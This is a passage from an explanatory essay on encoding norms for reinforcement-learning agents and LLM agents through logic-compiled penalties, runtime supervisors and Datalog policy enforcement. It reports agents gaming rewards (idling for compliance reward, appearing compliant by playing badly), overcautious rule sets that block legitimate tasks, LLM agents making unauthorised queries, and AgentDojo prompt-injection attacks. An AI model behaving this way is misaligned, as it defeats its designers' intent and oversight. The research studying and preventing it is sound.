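The best policy for the product is also the best for the original problem. An agent can follow it in the original environment by running its history through the automaton to find q, then taking the action the policy gives for (q, s). The transitions have the same probabilities and rewards, so the expected total reward is the same. Conversely, any policy for the original problem can be followed in the product with the same expected total. None can do better than the best product policy, because in a Markov decision process the best policy that uses only the current state does at least as well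 as any policy that remembers more.

A programmer can get the same benefit by adding `due` to the agent's inputs. Compilation does this automatically, which is an advantage over a reward function whose memory is hidden from the agent. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that, except in very simple cases, it is "virtually impossible" to devise the extra states and their rewards without a systematic technique, because the automaton can be enormous compared with the formula. They didn't test this with programmers, though, and a program with a few variables can also represent a very large number of states.

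### The missing number

The policy that the merchant learns is optimal for earnings and penalties added together. Whether it keeps the norm therefore depends on r. Suppose the merchant can choose among three routes:

- Route A passes many trees. It earns 10 points, and the merchant is always late.
- Route B is shorter. It earns 4 points, and the merchant is late with probability 0.2.
- Route C goes straight to the market. It earns nothing, and the merchant is never late.

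Leaving discounting aside, route A is worth 10 − r and route B is worth 4 − 0.2r. B beats A if

4 − 0.2r > 10 − r

which means that 0.8r > 6, or r > 7.5. Route C is worth 0, so it beats B once r exceeds 20.

| Penalty r | Route A | Route B | Route C | The merchant takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | B |
| 25 | −15 | −1 | 0 | C |

The same formula thus produces three merchants that behave differently. In general, to make the merchant choose the safer route, the penalty has to exceed the difference in earnings divided by the difference in the probability of a breach. If route B made the merchant late with probability 0.8, the threshold would rise from 7.5 to 30. The earnings and probabilities depend on the environment, and the designer often doesn't know them before training. Neither the formula nor the code above contains them, and the code leaves the value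 of r unspecified.

Compilation therefore determines when the agent receives the reward r, but not the value of r. The claim that it spares people from devising a reward function is only partly true unless something else supplies that value.

### What a learner gains from seeing the machine

The automaton can also speed up learning if the algorithm has access to its structure, as some algorithms for reward machines do. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that has to visit the left inner office, then the right one, and then return to its starting point. The robot earns 1, 2 and 10 points for the three stages, but only if it completes them in that order.

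An algorithm called QRM keeps a separate table of Q-values for each state of the machine and uses each real step to update all the tables. Suppose the robot walks into the right office without having been to the left one. It receives no reward, and ordinary Q-learning on the product would update a single value, for the current stage of the task. QRM also looks up the reward the robot would have received if it had already visited the left office, which is 2 points, and updates the table for that stage as well. It can do this because the machine's state doesn't affect how the robot moves through the building.

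Krug and Neider prove that their version of the algorithm converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The proof again builds the product and shows that the algorithm does what Q-learning would do there, except that it updates several states in parallel. In their experiments, the new methods outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and matched existing methods for reward machines. This is evidence for exposing the structure of a reward, whether or not it comes from a temporal formula, since people can also write reward machines by hand.

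Ordinary code can offer some of this too. If the merchant's reward function took `due` as an argument instead of storing it, the learning algorithm could call the function twice after each move, once with each value. That works as long as the memory has few possible values. A finite machine guarantees that the algorithm can enumerate them all, while a Python program with lists and counters doesn't.

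### From rewards for obedience to penalties for breaches

The name "restraining bolt" comes from *Star Wars*, where owners fit the device to droids to limit what they do. In the version by De Giacomo and colleagues, the bolt is a set of formulas with rewards, and it can use observations that the agent doesn't have. For example, a robot serving at a party knows where the drinks, snacks and guests are, but it can't identify the guests or remember who has received what. The bolt has that information, and its formulas require one drink and one snack for each guest, and no alcohol for minors. The robot receives only the states of the bolt's automata and the rewards.

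De Giacomo and colleagues also tested the idea on the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. They attached the same bolt to two agents, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also shoot. Both learned to do this, the first in an hour and the second in five minutes, though their walls differed slightly. The time limits were long enough that the agents always found a policy satisfying the formula, so the experiments show that the method can work but reveal little about how often it fails.

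Their proof that the agent doesn't need the bolt's observations has a weak point. It assumes that these observations don't help predict the next step once the agent's own state and the automaton's state are known. This is doubtful in Breakout, because the ball bounces off whichever bricks remain, and the agent's five inputs describe only the paddle and the ball. The later versions for norms avoid this problem because their labels depend on the state and action in the agent's own decision process.

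The original bolt rewards the agent for making a formula true. When the formula expresses a norm, this can encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, if the rule is that the merchant must negotiate when bandits attack, a merchant who never meets a bandit complies at every step. If compliance earns 5 points a step, staying at home for a hundred steps earns 500, so the merchant has an incentive to prolong the game as much as possible.

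In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalised violations instead of rewarding compliance, so the idle merchant no longer gets a reward for avoiding violations. However, the designer still had to find the penalties by trial and error, which becomes laborious when norms conflict. De Giacomo and colleagues had also left this problem open. They noted that designing the bolt requires knowing the order of magnitude of the agent's other rewards, but considered the choice of exact scale outside the scope of their paper.

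### Penalties from a ranking

In the 2025 version, the ordered normative restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms and the method calculates the penalties from that ranking. Neufeld and colleagues treat each norm as a separate objective with its own Q-function, which estimates the number of future violations. The ranking is strict, like the levels of weak constraints in Answer Set Programming, so a lower norm only affects the choice among policies that violate the higher ones as little as possible. The agent's ordinary reward comes last.

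An algorithm called convex hull value iteration first finds every policy that would be optimal under some choice of penalties. The designer's ranking determines which of these is the target. Linear programming then finds the penalties with the smallest sum that make the target policy beat each of the others by at least a small margin.

For the three routes, the ranking puts punctuality above earnings, so the target is route C, which is never late. C beats A only if r > 10 and B only if r > 20, so the method would return a penalty just above 20. A designer who thought route B was a sensible compromise couldn't get it from this ranking.

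Neufeld and colleagues prove that every policy optimal under the calculated penalties respects the ranking. They also prove that, where norms don't conflict, a policy optimal for every norm minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count for less than one immediate violation, so minimising the discounted count may lead to the two later violations instead of the immediate one.

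In the main test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sundown and the second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market went through a dangerous area, so the norms conflicted. The method took about two and a half hours to compute penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant crossed the unavoidable dangerous area to reach the market on time but avoided a second one, although the route through it offered more resources.

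The penalty for the less important norm is almost four times as large as the other, because a penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and the second dangerous area offered large rewards. Anyone who read the penalties as a measure of importance would rank the norms backwards. A hand-written reward function with the same penalties would be just as misleading, and its author might never have written down the ranking.

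Another test combined the ban on dangerous areas with the duty to negotiate after an attack there, which in this game means handing over the goods. The penalties were 2.9 for entering and 67.7 for failing to negotiate. Few people would have guessed those figures. The case for compilation is stronger here than for the formula alone, since the method derives the timing of the penalties from the formulas and their size from the ranking. However, the calculation soon becomes infeasible as the environment grows.

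### Pac-Man with neural networks

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues gave up the exact calculation to use deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks. They trained agents with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions. The network received 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions, and the current state of each norm's automaton.

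The Pac-Man maze was smaller than the one described earlier, with 55 pellets and a maximum score of 1795, again including 800 points for ghosts. There were seven types of agent, one without norms and six with different combinations of these:

- a ban on eating ghosts ("vegan");
- a permission to eat the blue ghost, which turns the vegan into a "vegetarian";
- a duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 ("hungry");
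- a duty to stop for a turn after eating a ghost ("penalty").

To find the size of each penalty, the researchers ran an automated search. It made 100 attempts for each combination, with penalties between 50 and 5000 points, and trained five agents per attempt. The search for the vegan agent settled on 1637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. The researchers then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and let each play 10,000 games. These are some of the averages per game:

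| Norms | Algorithm | Ghost ban broken | Hungry duty broken | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | DQN | – | 0.12 | 82% | 1438 |
| Hungry | PPO | – | 0.06 | 83% | 1441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
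| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | DQN | 0.86 | 0.12 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | 1.10 | 0.03 | 90% | 1030 |

Under the simple ban, violations fell from about 3.7 a game to fewer than one in a hundred games, and the vegan agents won more often than the unrestricted ones. With DQN, the vegetarian agents ate the blue ghost about as often as an agent without norms, but with PPO they ate it less than half as often, so the permission had only part of its intended effect. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the two ghosts apart.

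The hungry and vegan norms contradict each other, and hungry had priority. Any game in which Pac-Man reaches 100 points must break one of them, so the best possible result in a normal game is one violation. PPO came close, usually by eating a single ghost and then eating no more. DQN averaged a total of only 0.5 violations a game, but its agents won 18% of their games and scored 44 points on average. At least half of its games must therefore have had no violations. In those games Pac-Man ate no ghost and never reached 100 points, so the deadline for the hungry duty never arrived. Penalties avoid rewarding an agent for idling, but an agent can still appear compliant because it plays badly.

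DQN agents trained on images of the game learned the ban even better, violating it about once in a thousand games. On average, they broke the hungry duty about as often as the DQN agents that learned from features, but won fewer games. Training on images failed for the combinations that included both hungry and vegan. The penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, long after the moves that caused it, while the penalty for eating one is immediate. The network's inputs again included the automaton's state. Making a reward Markovian ensures that a best policy exists on the product, but a learning algorithm can still fail to find it.

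### A car that never leaves the garage

Neufeld and colleagues also gave up the strict ranking, for a reason unrelated to computing time. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage. The ranking first selects the policies with the fewest expected collisions. Staying in the garage carries no risk of a collision, while driving always carries a small one, however careful the car is. The passenger's wish to go somewhere ranks lower, so it never affects the choice.

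The same thing happened to the merchant's route B. A strict ranking allows no trade-offs between levels, so even a tiny risk to the top norm outweighs any benefit to lower norms. When some risk is unavoidable, the agent may also ignore all its other norms to reduce that risk slightly.

The search for Pac-Man's penalties therefore used a softer measure of how good a trained agent is:

ζ = (average score ÷ highest possible score) + b^w(1) · c₁ + b^w(2) · c₂ + …

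Here c₁ measures compliance with the first norm, from 0 for the maximum number of violations to 1 for none. The norm's rank is w(1), with higher numbers for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The base b determines how much more each rank counts than the one below. If b is large enough, the formula reproduces the strict ranking. The researchers chose b = 10, which means a big improvement in a minor norm can make up for a small loss in a major one. When they raised b for the hungry vegetarian, the agent complied with the hungry duty only marginally better and ate forbidden ghosts considerably more often.

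This is probably a better place for the human decision than the penalties, because a designer can discuss whether one norm should count ten times as much as another without knowing what a ghost is worth. But the formulas don't contain b either, and the measure ζ is procedural, since it is a function that computes a score from finished games. In this system, logic defines what counts as a violation, and a scoring function determines how violations trade off against one another and against success in the game.

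### Rewards from provers and judges

A designer can also leave out the automaton and let a reasoning program compute the reward during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* does this with the SPINdle theorem prover. At each step, software translates the state of the game and the norms into defeasible deontic logic. If the prover can derive that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty. Otherwise it receives nothing.

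This approach suits norms that depend on definitions. In the experiment, Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. The prover followed this chain to find the forbidden moves. A programmer would have to work through it beforehand, though that isn't difficult for a chain this short.

The paper also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best. Doubling it doubles the expected penalty of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. A penalty of 1 point is therefore enough if the agent first finds the actions with the lowest expected penalty, then chooses the one among them with the highest expected score. But this is the strict ranking again, and it has the same garage problem. The paper's other method adds the two objectives together, so the designer needs a weight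 for the norms, which serves the same purpose as r.

Both methods learned the same policy in a tiny maze with one ghost. They reduced the average number of ghosts eaten from 0.851 to 0.142 a game, while the share of games won rose from 68.5% to 82%. That is a large reduction but far from full compliance. Giving every breach the same penalty is also a problem for contrary-to-duty obligations. Once the agent can no longer fulfil the primary duty, it loses the same amount whether it fulfils the secondary duty or ignores it, so in the gentle murder example the penalty gives it no reason to murder gently. Graded penalties would help, but they bring back the question of how large each one should be.

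In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, separate "judging agents" compute the rewards. The learning agents are households, offices and a school that buy, store and share electricity. Each judge represents one value, such as affordability or environmental sustainability, and classifies the parts of an action as moral, immoral or neutral. Under one rule, buying up to 100 watts from the national grid supports sustainability and buying more defeats it. The judge's score is the number of moral verdicts divided by the total number of moral and immoral ones. If one judge gives 1 and another gives 1/3, the learning agent's reward is the average, 2/3.

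The work acknowledges a disadvantage of such rules. A household that cuts its purchases from 2000 watts to 101 gets the same reward, so it receives no signal that it is moving in the right direction. A numerical formula can respond to every watt. The work's example of such a formula is the difference between an agent's consumption and 110% of the average, though as printed it has the wrong sign and would reward higher consumption.

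A second set of judges uses arguments that can attack one another. For example, "the agent gave energy away" counts in a household's favour, but "the agent hoarded energy beforehand" can defeat it. This makes the reward easier to correct when an agent exploits it. The surviving arguments still don't determine a number, and the study tries five formulas for turning them into a score. The agents scored above 0.9 out of 1 in every test with these judges. With the rule-based judges, results ranged from nearly 1 for affordability to about 0.5 for inclusiveness, which concerns how equally comfort is shared. These scores are averages of the rewards the judges give, so they show that the agents learned to satisfy the judges.

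### Compiled against hand-written rewards

None of these experiments compares a compiled reward with a hand-written one on the same task. The judging agents replaced numerical reward functions from earlier work on the same electricity grid, but the study didn't compare the two. Neufeld and colleagues compared their Pac-Man agents with an agent that had no norms and with two other logic-based methods. For the vegan norm, those two methods left 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, compared with 0.005 and 0.009 for the restraining bolts. These figures help only with choosing among logic-based methods.

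Comparing the compiled reward with hand-written code would be pointless for the vegan norm, because a programmer who subtracts 1637 points for each ghost eaten has written the same reward that the compiler produces. The same is true of the hungry duty, provided that the programmer tracks whether Pac-Man has eaten and includes this in the agent's inputs. A learning algorithm receives only states and numbers, so the agent would learn equally well from either version. Compilation can help only where the programmer would have written a different reward, by forgetting to track past events, mishandling a deadline or guessing a poor penalty, so measuring its advantage would require testing programmers as well as agents.

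## Keeping norms apart from the agent and revising them

An agent trained on a penalty needs retraining when the norm changes, whether a person wrote the penalty or a compiler generated it. Some advocates of logical rules therefore keep the norms out of training and put them in a separate component that checks the agent's moves during play.

Proponents of keeping norms apart from the agent claim that the norms can stay outside its control flow, so that neither its program nor its policy refers to them, and that people can then change the norms one rule at a time. The first claim can be true of a system when the second is not, because a norm in a separate file is still hard to revise if every exception means rewriting the file.

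### Elaboration tolerance

*Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) gave a name to the ease of adding afterthoughts, one of the advantages of declarative sentences listed in 1959. A representation is elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can adapt it to new facts without starting again.

In McCarthy's test case, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. A compact program can represent each state of the puzzle with only three digits, for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and a simple search finds a solution with eleven crossings.

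Now suppose there is a bridge, or that each bank has one oar and a boat carrying two people needs both. A person who hears the extra sentence understands the new puzzle at once. The three digits cannot represent oars or bridges, so a programmer would have to redesign them. McCarthy wants a formalism in which people can make such changes by adding sentences. He uses the phrase "education by brain surgery" for the alternative of editing an existing formula, which requires knowing its exact form.

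Logical notation doesn't guarantee elaboration tolerance. McCarthy also wrote the three-digit version in logic and found that it had very little tolerance, because its axioms fix the set of possible states. Even adding a sentence can have unintended consequences. In one variant, a missionary is Jesus, who can walk on water. McCarthy expresses this by saying that if a group can cross, so can the same group with Jesus added. But an earlier formula limits a crossing group to two people. If both statements are strict, two ordinary missionaries can no longer cross, because then they could also cross with Jesus, which would make three.

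The new sentence can override the limit only if the logic permits it. McCarthy argues more generally that elaboration tolerance requires nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel earlier conclusions, as it can with defeasible rules.

One of McCarthy's changes is easier to make in ordinary code than in logic. Adding a sentence to raise the number of missionaries from three to four would contradict the original sentence, so someone has to find the 3s in the formulas and replace them. In a program with the setting `missionaries = 3`, they only have to edit that value.

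### A supervisor in the control loop

The normative supervisor applies the idea of separate, revisable rules to a learning agent. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presented the first version in 2021, and the team tested it more extensively in 2022. It sits between the part of the agent that identifies the current state and the policy that chooses an action. At each move of Pac-Man, the following happens:

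1. The agent sends the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and a list of the available actions.
2. A translator turns this information into logical facts. It also generates the definitions that matter in this position, for example that a ghost at (2,4) is within northern range of Pac-Man at (2,3).
3. The theorem prover SPINdle combines the facts and definitions with the norms and derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
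4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions from the list.
5. The policy picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

If no action is left after step 4, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it adds the assumption that the action is obligatory, runs the prover again and checks the log. The action's score is the number of rules that applied minus the number that the assumption defeated, and the policy chooses among the actions with the highest score. This method counts all rules equally, however serious they are, so an author who writes one ban as two rules may double its weight.

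The policy contains nothing about norms, and the norms contain nothing about Q-values, so researchers can replace either one. Ordinary code can provide the same separation:

```
def choose(state, actions):
    allowed = [a for a in actions if not forbidden(state, a)]
    return best(state, allowed or least_bad(state, actions))
```

The norms stay outside the policy whether the function `forbidden` calls a theorem prover or runs a dozen if-statements. If logic has an advantage here, it is that people can change what `forbidden` does more easily.

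### A thousand games at a time

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers trained agents on 250 games, with the game's score as the reward, and then had them play batches of 1,000 games. The "hungry" agent could distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones and learned to eat the scared ones. The "safe" agent couldn't tell them apart during training, so it learned to avoid all ghosts. These are the results with and without the supervisor:

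| Norms | Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | hungry | 90.9% | 1608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| None | safe | 90.5% | 1208 | 0.007 | 0.060 |
| Vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Vegetarian | hungry | 89.3% | 1344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, avoiding danger | hungry | 90.1% | 1361 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
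| Vegan, cautious | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | hungry | 0% | −175 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ban on eating ghosts cut the number the hungry agent ate from 0.87 of each colour per game to about 0.02, and the agent won as often as before. Its average score fell by about 400 points, most of which it had earned by eating ghosts. In nearly all the remaining violations in the supervisor's log, Pac-Man was in a corridor or corner with scared ghosts on both sides, so every available move could lead to eating one.

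The safe agent, trained crudely and without logical norms, complied with this one ban almost as well as the supervised hungry agent. It ate 0.067 ghosts per game in total, compared with 0.043 for the hungry agent, and their scores were nearly the same. The supervisor has an advantage when the norms change, because the safe agent would have to learn again before it could start eating orange ghosts.

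### Removing a rule and adding others

The vegan norm in the experiments consists of two rules, one for each colour of ghost. To make Pac-Man vegetarian, the researchers deleted the rule for orange ghosts. Without retraining, the agent went back to eating about as many orange ghosts as before.

In a preliminary test of 100 games, with an agent trained on only 100 games, the vegetarian Pac-Man ate one blue (scared) ghost. The log showed that Pac-Man and the ghost had entered the cell with the power pellet at the same time. The game makes ghosts scared as soon as Pac-Man has moved, and only then determines who eats whom. The ghost wasn't yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move broke no rule.

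The researchers responded with a new norm, "avoid danger", which forbids Pac-Man from entering certain cells when a ghost is nearby. The norm is short, but it needed definitions of which coordinates are dangerous, when a ghost counts as near them, and which moves count as entering. Adding one norm can therefore mean adding many rules, even if none of the old ones change.

With the new norm, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. But when the researchers repeated the test over 1,000 games with the better-trained agent, it ate none with or without the norm. The one ghost eaten in the preliminary test is too little evidence to measure the benefit of avoiding danger. The log was more clearly useful because it showed the researchers exactly how a legal move had led to a forbidden result.

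Next, the researchers tried to prevent vegan Pac-Man from eating any ghosts by keeping him away from the power pellets that make the ghosts scared. The cautious version forbids the cells that contain these pellets, and the over-cautious version forbids regions of 3 by 4 cells around them. Pac-Man ate no ghosts under either version, but he won only 13.9% of his games under the cautious version and none under the over-cautious one.

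The over-cautious version was bound to lose, because the forbidden regions also contain ordinary food pellets, which Pac-Man has to eat to win. The cautious version could have won, since power pellets don't count towards clearing the maze, but it usually didn't, for two reasons. The forbidden cells created four new places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man, and the supervisor blocked him from escaping across a power pellet even to avoid losing. Pac-Man was also still using a policy learned before the rules changed.

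### How a policy gets stuck

A made-up position shows how this happens. Pac-Man stands just west of a power pellet, and the policy's preferred route runs across it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 1 point per move, suppose that the actions have these Q-values:

- East, across the pellet: 50.
- Stop: −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44. The calculation assumes that Pac-Man goes east on the following move.
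- West: −1 + 0.9 × 44 = 38.6. The calculation assumes that Pac-Man then turns around and comes back.

The supervisor removes East, so the policy picks Stop, which has a high value only because it would let Pac-Man go East on the next move. But the supervisor blocks East again, and because Pac-Man's position and the Q-values are the same, he stops again. He stays there until a ghost changes the situation, possibly by eating him.

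Now suppose there is a longer way around to the west, worth 30 points from where Pac-Man stands. If the agent had learned with the filter in place, its Q-values would reflect only permitted moves. West would be worth 30 and Stop −1 + 0.9 × 30 = 26, so Pac-Man would take the long way. The real agent estimated its Q-values from a few features of the game, so the numbers would be less tidy, but the researchers describe the same behaviour and give the same explanation. They concluded that it would be better to combine the supervisor with a method that learns the goal and the norms together.

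A filter written in Python would have the same problem and leave Pac-Man standing in the same cell. The vegan ban caused little trouble because the policy could already win without eating ghosts. How well an agent copes with a new rule depends on how much of its usual behavior the rule blocks, which is hard to tell from the rule alone.

### Changing a norm that the agent has learned

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* moves the supervisor into training so the agent can learn to plan around the norms. The drawback is that even a small change to the norms requires retraining. Neufeld and colleagues say this must be done from scratch, though an agent might save some time by starting from its old Q-values.

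Restraining bolts normally have the same limitation. In the version by De Giacomo and colleagues, the norms belong to an authority that may be independent of the agent's designer, but a new formula still has no effect until the agent has trained with it.

The 2025 method for calculating penalties offers a way around this for some changes, because Neufeld and colleagues gave each norm its own Q-function. When the merchant has to act, the software adds these to the Q-function for earnings:

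value of a = Q(s, a) + r₁f₁Q₁(s, a) + r₂f₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q is the expected future earnings, and Qᵢ is minus the expected discounted number of future violations of norm i. The penalty for violating that norm is rᵢ, and fᵢ is 1 when the norm is in force and 0 when it is suspended.

Suppose a ban on cutting wood has a penalty of 88.1 and the merchant is standing at a tree. Cutting it leads to earnings of 10 and one violation, while walking on leads to earnings of 6 and no violations. With the ban in force, cutting is worth 10 − 88.1 = −78.1, so the merchant walks on. With the ban suspended, cutting is worth 10, so the merchant cuts. Changing f from 1 to 0 suspends the ban without further learning. The penalties may need recalculating, but the computationally intensive search for all the candidate policies doesn't have to run again.

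The researchers demonstrated this with a permission that took effect partway through the journey. The merchant was forbidden to cut wood, but after 15 steps could do so if carrying none. The permission's weight exactly cancelled the penalty of 88.1. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second after the permission had started, and left the others alone. This is a single demonstration on a small map. The designers had also included the permission from the beginning, and a norm that nobody anticipated has no Q-function to switch on.

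The formula also has a subtler weakness, which is that the merchant's new behaviour is at least as good as the old under the changed norms but may not be the best possible. The Q-functions estimate what will happen if the merchant acts now and then follows the policy learned in training. If someone suspends the ban on cutting wood, the estimated earnings from a step towards a distant tree are still calculated as if the merchant will leave the tree alone on arrival. The merchant therefore has a reason to cut trees along the way but not to make a detour for one. This is a milder form of Pac-Man's problem with the power pellet.

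| Where the norm acts | What a change requires | Planning around the changed norm |
|---|---|---|
| In a single combined reward | More training | Yes, after training |
| In a filter before each move | Nothing, the change applies at the next move | No |
| In a Q-function of its own | Flipping a switch for a known norm, training for a new one | In part |

The notation again makes no difference, because a line of Python can signal violations of the wood ban to the ban's Q-function as well as an automaton can.

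### The reply on behalf of code

Comparing logical rules with a tangle of nested conditions is unfair to programmers, who have spent decades learning to avoid such tangles. They put decisions that are likely to change into separate modules or configuration files, and they can compute each part of a reward in its own function. The supervisor's first revision takes the same effort in a well-organised program:

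```
BANNED = ["blue", "orange"]

def forbidden(state, action):
    return any(could_eat(state, action, c) for c in BANNED)
```

Deleting `"orange"` from the list makes Pac-Man vegetarian. A configuration file consists of independent components, and McCarthy acknowledges that elaborating a theory with that structure is fairly easy when the change only gives some components new values.

Logicians have also borrowed from programmers. *Elaboration Tolerance Through Object-Orientation* (2004) organises a temporal logic into objects that belong to classes, as in object-oriented programming, and applies it to McCarthy's 19 variations of the puzzle. If logic needs a technique from software engineering to become easier to revise, modularity can hardly be what distinguishes it from code.

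Code is harder to revise when someone wants a change that no existing setting covers. Suppose Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts, but not after he has already eaten one, unless he would otherwise lose. The programmer can add conditions to `forbidden` one by one, or build something more general, such as a list of rules with priorities and a procedure for settling conflicts. The second solution is a small rule language, and anyone who wants to know exactly what its rules mean has to read the program that interprets them.

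Defeasible deontic logic already provides such a language. An author can work out from its definition what will happen if a new rule conflicts with an old one, whether one of them has priority or neither does. Beyond modularity, then, logic adds a fixed method for combining rules that people wrote separately, perhaps years apart. In the first version of the supervisor, Neufeld and colleagues wrote the vegan ban as a defeasible rule, although nothing conflicted with it, in case they wanted to add other norms later.

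The method is most useful when exceptions accumulate and several people write them. It is more complex than a single ban on eating ghosts requires. It also doesn't determine which exceptions to write. Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that people often have to write the norms by hand, and that it can be even harder to find the reasons that suspend a norm and the further reasons that reinstate it.

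### Effects far from the new rule

The feature that makes defeasible rules easy to add also makes their effects hard to contain. Suppose that Pac-Man's norms include these two rules:

```
personhood:  ghost(G)   ⇒  person(G)
respect:     person(G)  ⇒  must not eat(G)
```

Later, another author is working on a different part of the system, perhaps a rule about greeting people, and decides that scared ghosts shouldn't count:

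```
panic:       scared(G)  ⇒  not person(G)
panic > personhood
```

The new lines remove the ban on eating ghosts without mentioning eating or changing the `respect` rule. Pac-Man can only eat ghosts when they are scared, and scared ghosts no longer count as people, so `respect` never applies when he could eat one. Leaving out the priority wouldn't restore the ban, because the two rules about personhood would then block each other and the prover still couldn't establish that a scared ghost is a person.

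In classical logic, adding a statement never removes a conclusion. A defeasible logic lacks this guarantee so that it can allow exceptions. Any addition might therefore cancel a conclusion elsewhere, and rule writers have to recheck the old cases after each change.

Programs have the same weakness, as Winograd noted about subroutines. If `forbidden` calls a function `is_person`, editing that function affects every part of the program that uses it. These effects are easier for people to trace in a typical program, though, because `is_person` has one definition and a programmer can look up where it is called. Anyone can add a rule about personhood anywhere in a set of defeasible rules, so a reader has to search for all the rules that support or oppose it. Software can do this search, but someone who glanced only at the two original lines would get the wrong answer.

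### Rules around language models

The same design has become common for agents built on large language models, such as customer-service assistants that can look up orders and cancel flights. Companies usually give these agents their policies as written instructions, which the agents don't always follow. Companies also often can't retrain the models they use, which makes rules outside the model especially attractive. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that developers typically rewrite each policy for each application in imperative code, which is hard to audit or reuse, and proposes a temporal logic to complement such code.

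Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured the effect of external rules with a system called FORGE. Its rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules originally developed for querying databases. One rule for an airline, slightly simplified, blocks the booking of checked bags that the customer hasn't requested:

```
Deny(a) :- books_flight(a), bags(a) > 0, not customer_asked_for_bags.
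```

FORGE intercepts each action before it takes effect, collects facts about the action and the events that may have influenced it, and evaluates the rules. A denial overrides a permission, and if the rules produce neither, a default applies. The agent's reasoning loop stays the same. The separation again came from ordinary software engineering, since the researchers attached FORGE to the agent with aspect-oriented programming, a technique for inserting extra code at chosen points in a program.

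The main test ran three language models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with four attempts at each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. The agents had the written policy in their instructions both with and without FORGE. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81%.

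In another test, a group of agents had to get approval before consulting a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries over 15 trials. With it they made none, and they reached the correct answer in all 15 trials either way. FORGE blocked 40 attempts and gave the agents the reason, so they requested approval and tried again. Pac-Man's policy couldn't use an explanation, so it kept returning to the blocked move. A language model can change its plan mid-task, so adding a filter it never trained with is less of a problem.

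On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the documents and messages that an agent reads, FORGE's rules reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. But they also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a stricter set of rules in the same system, the agents completed only 33.2%. The cautious Pac-Man also got less done when it complied.

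These experiments compare agents with external rules to agents without them, or one set of rules to another. They don't compare Datalog with the same checks in Python, so they are better evidence for enforcing rules outside the agent than for writing them in logical notation. Such enforcement doesn't always help, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from similar gates on τ²-bench.

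*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives a practical example of a rule with distant effects. It uses a language model to turn written policies into rules that allow or block an agent's actions. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could start. The English clause seems harmless because people understand that it doesn't apply to authentication itself. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns, about its own rules for agents' tools, that a rule engine that always gives the same answer to the same input can still give the wrong one if an exception is missing.

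Yu and colleagues found that such defects were common. Their software repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop because the rules couldn't work as written. With the corrected rules, the share of the agent's state-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

Some faulty rules pass all the structural checks. During development, one rule blocked 95.9% of the relevant actions in conversations that the agent had completed successfully. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying the rules over recordings of the agent at work.

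## How well people read logical rules and reward code

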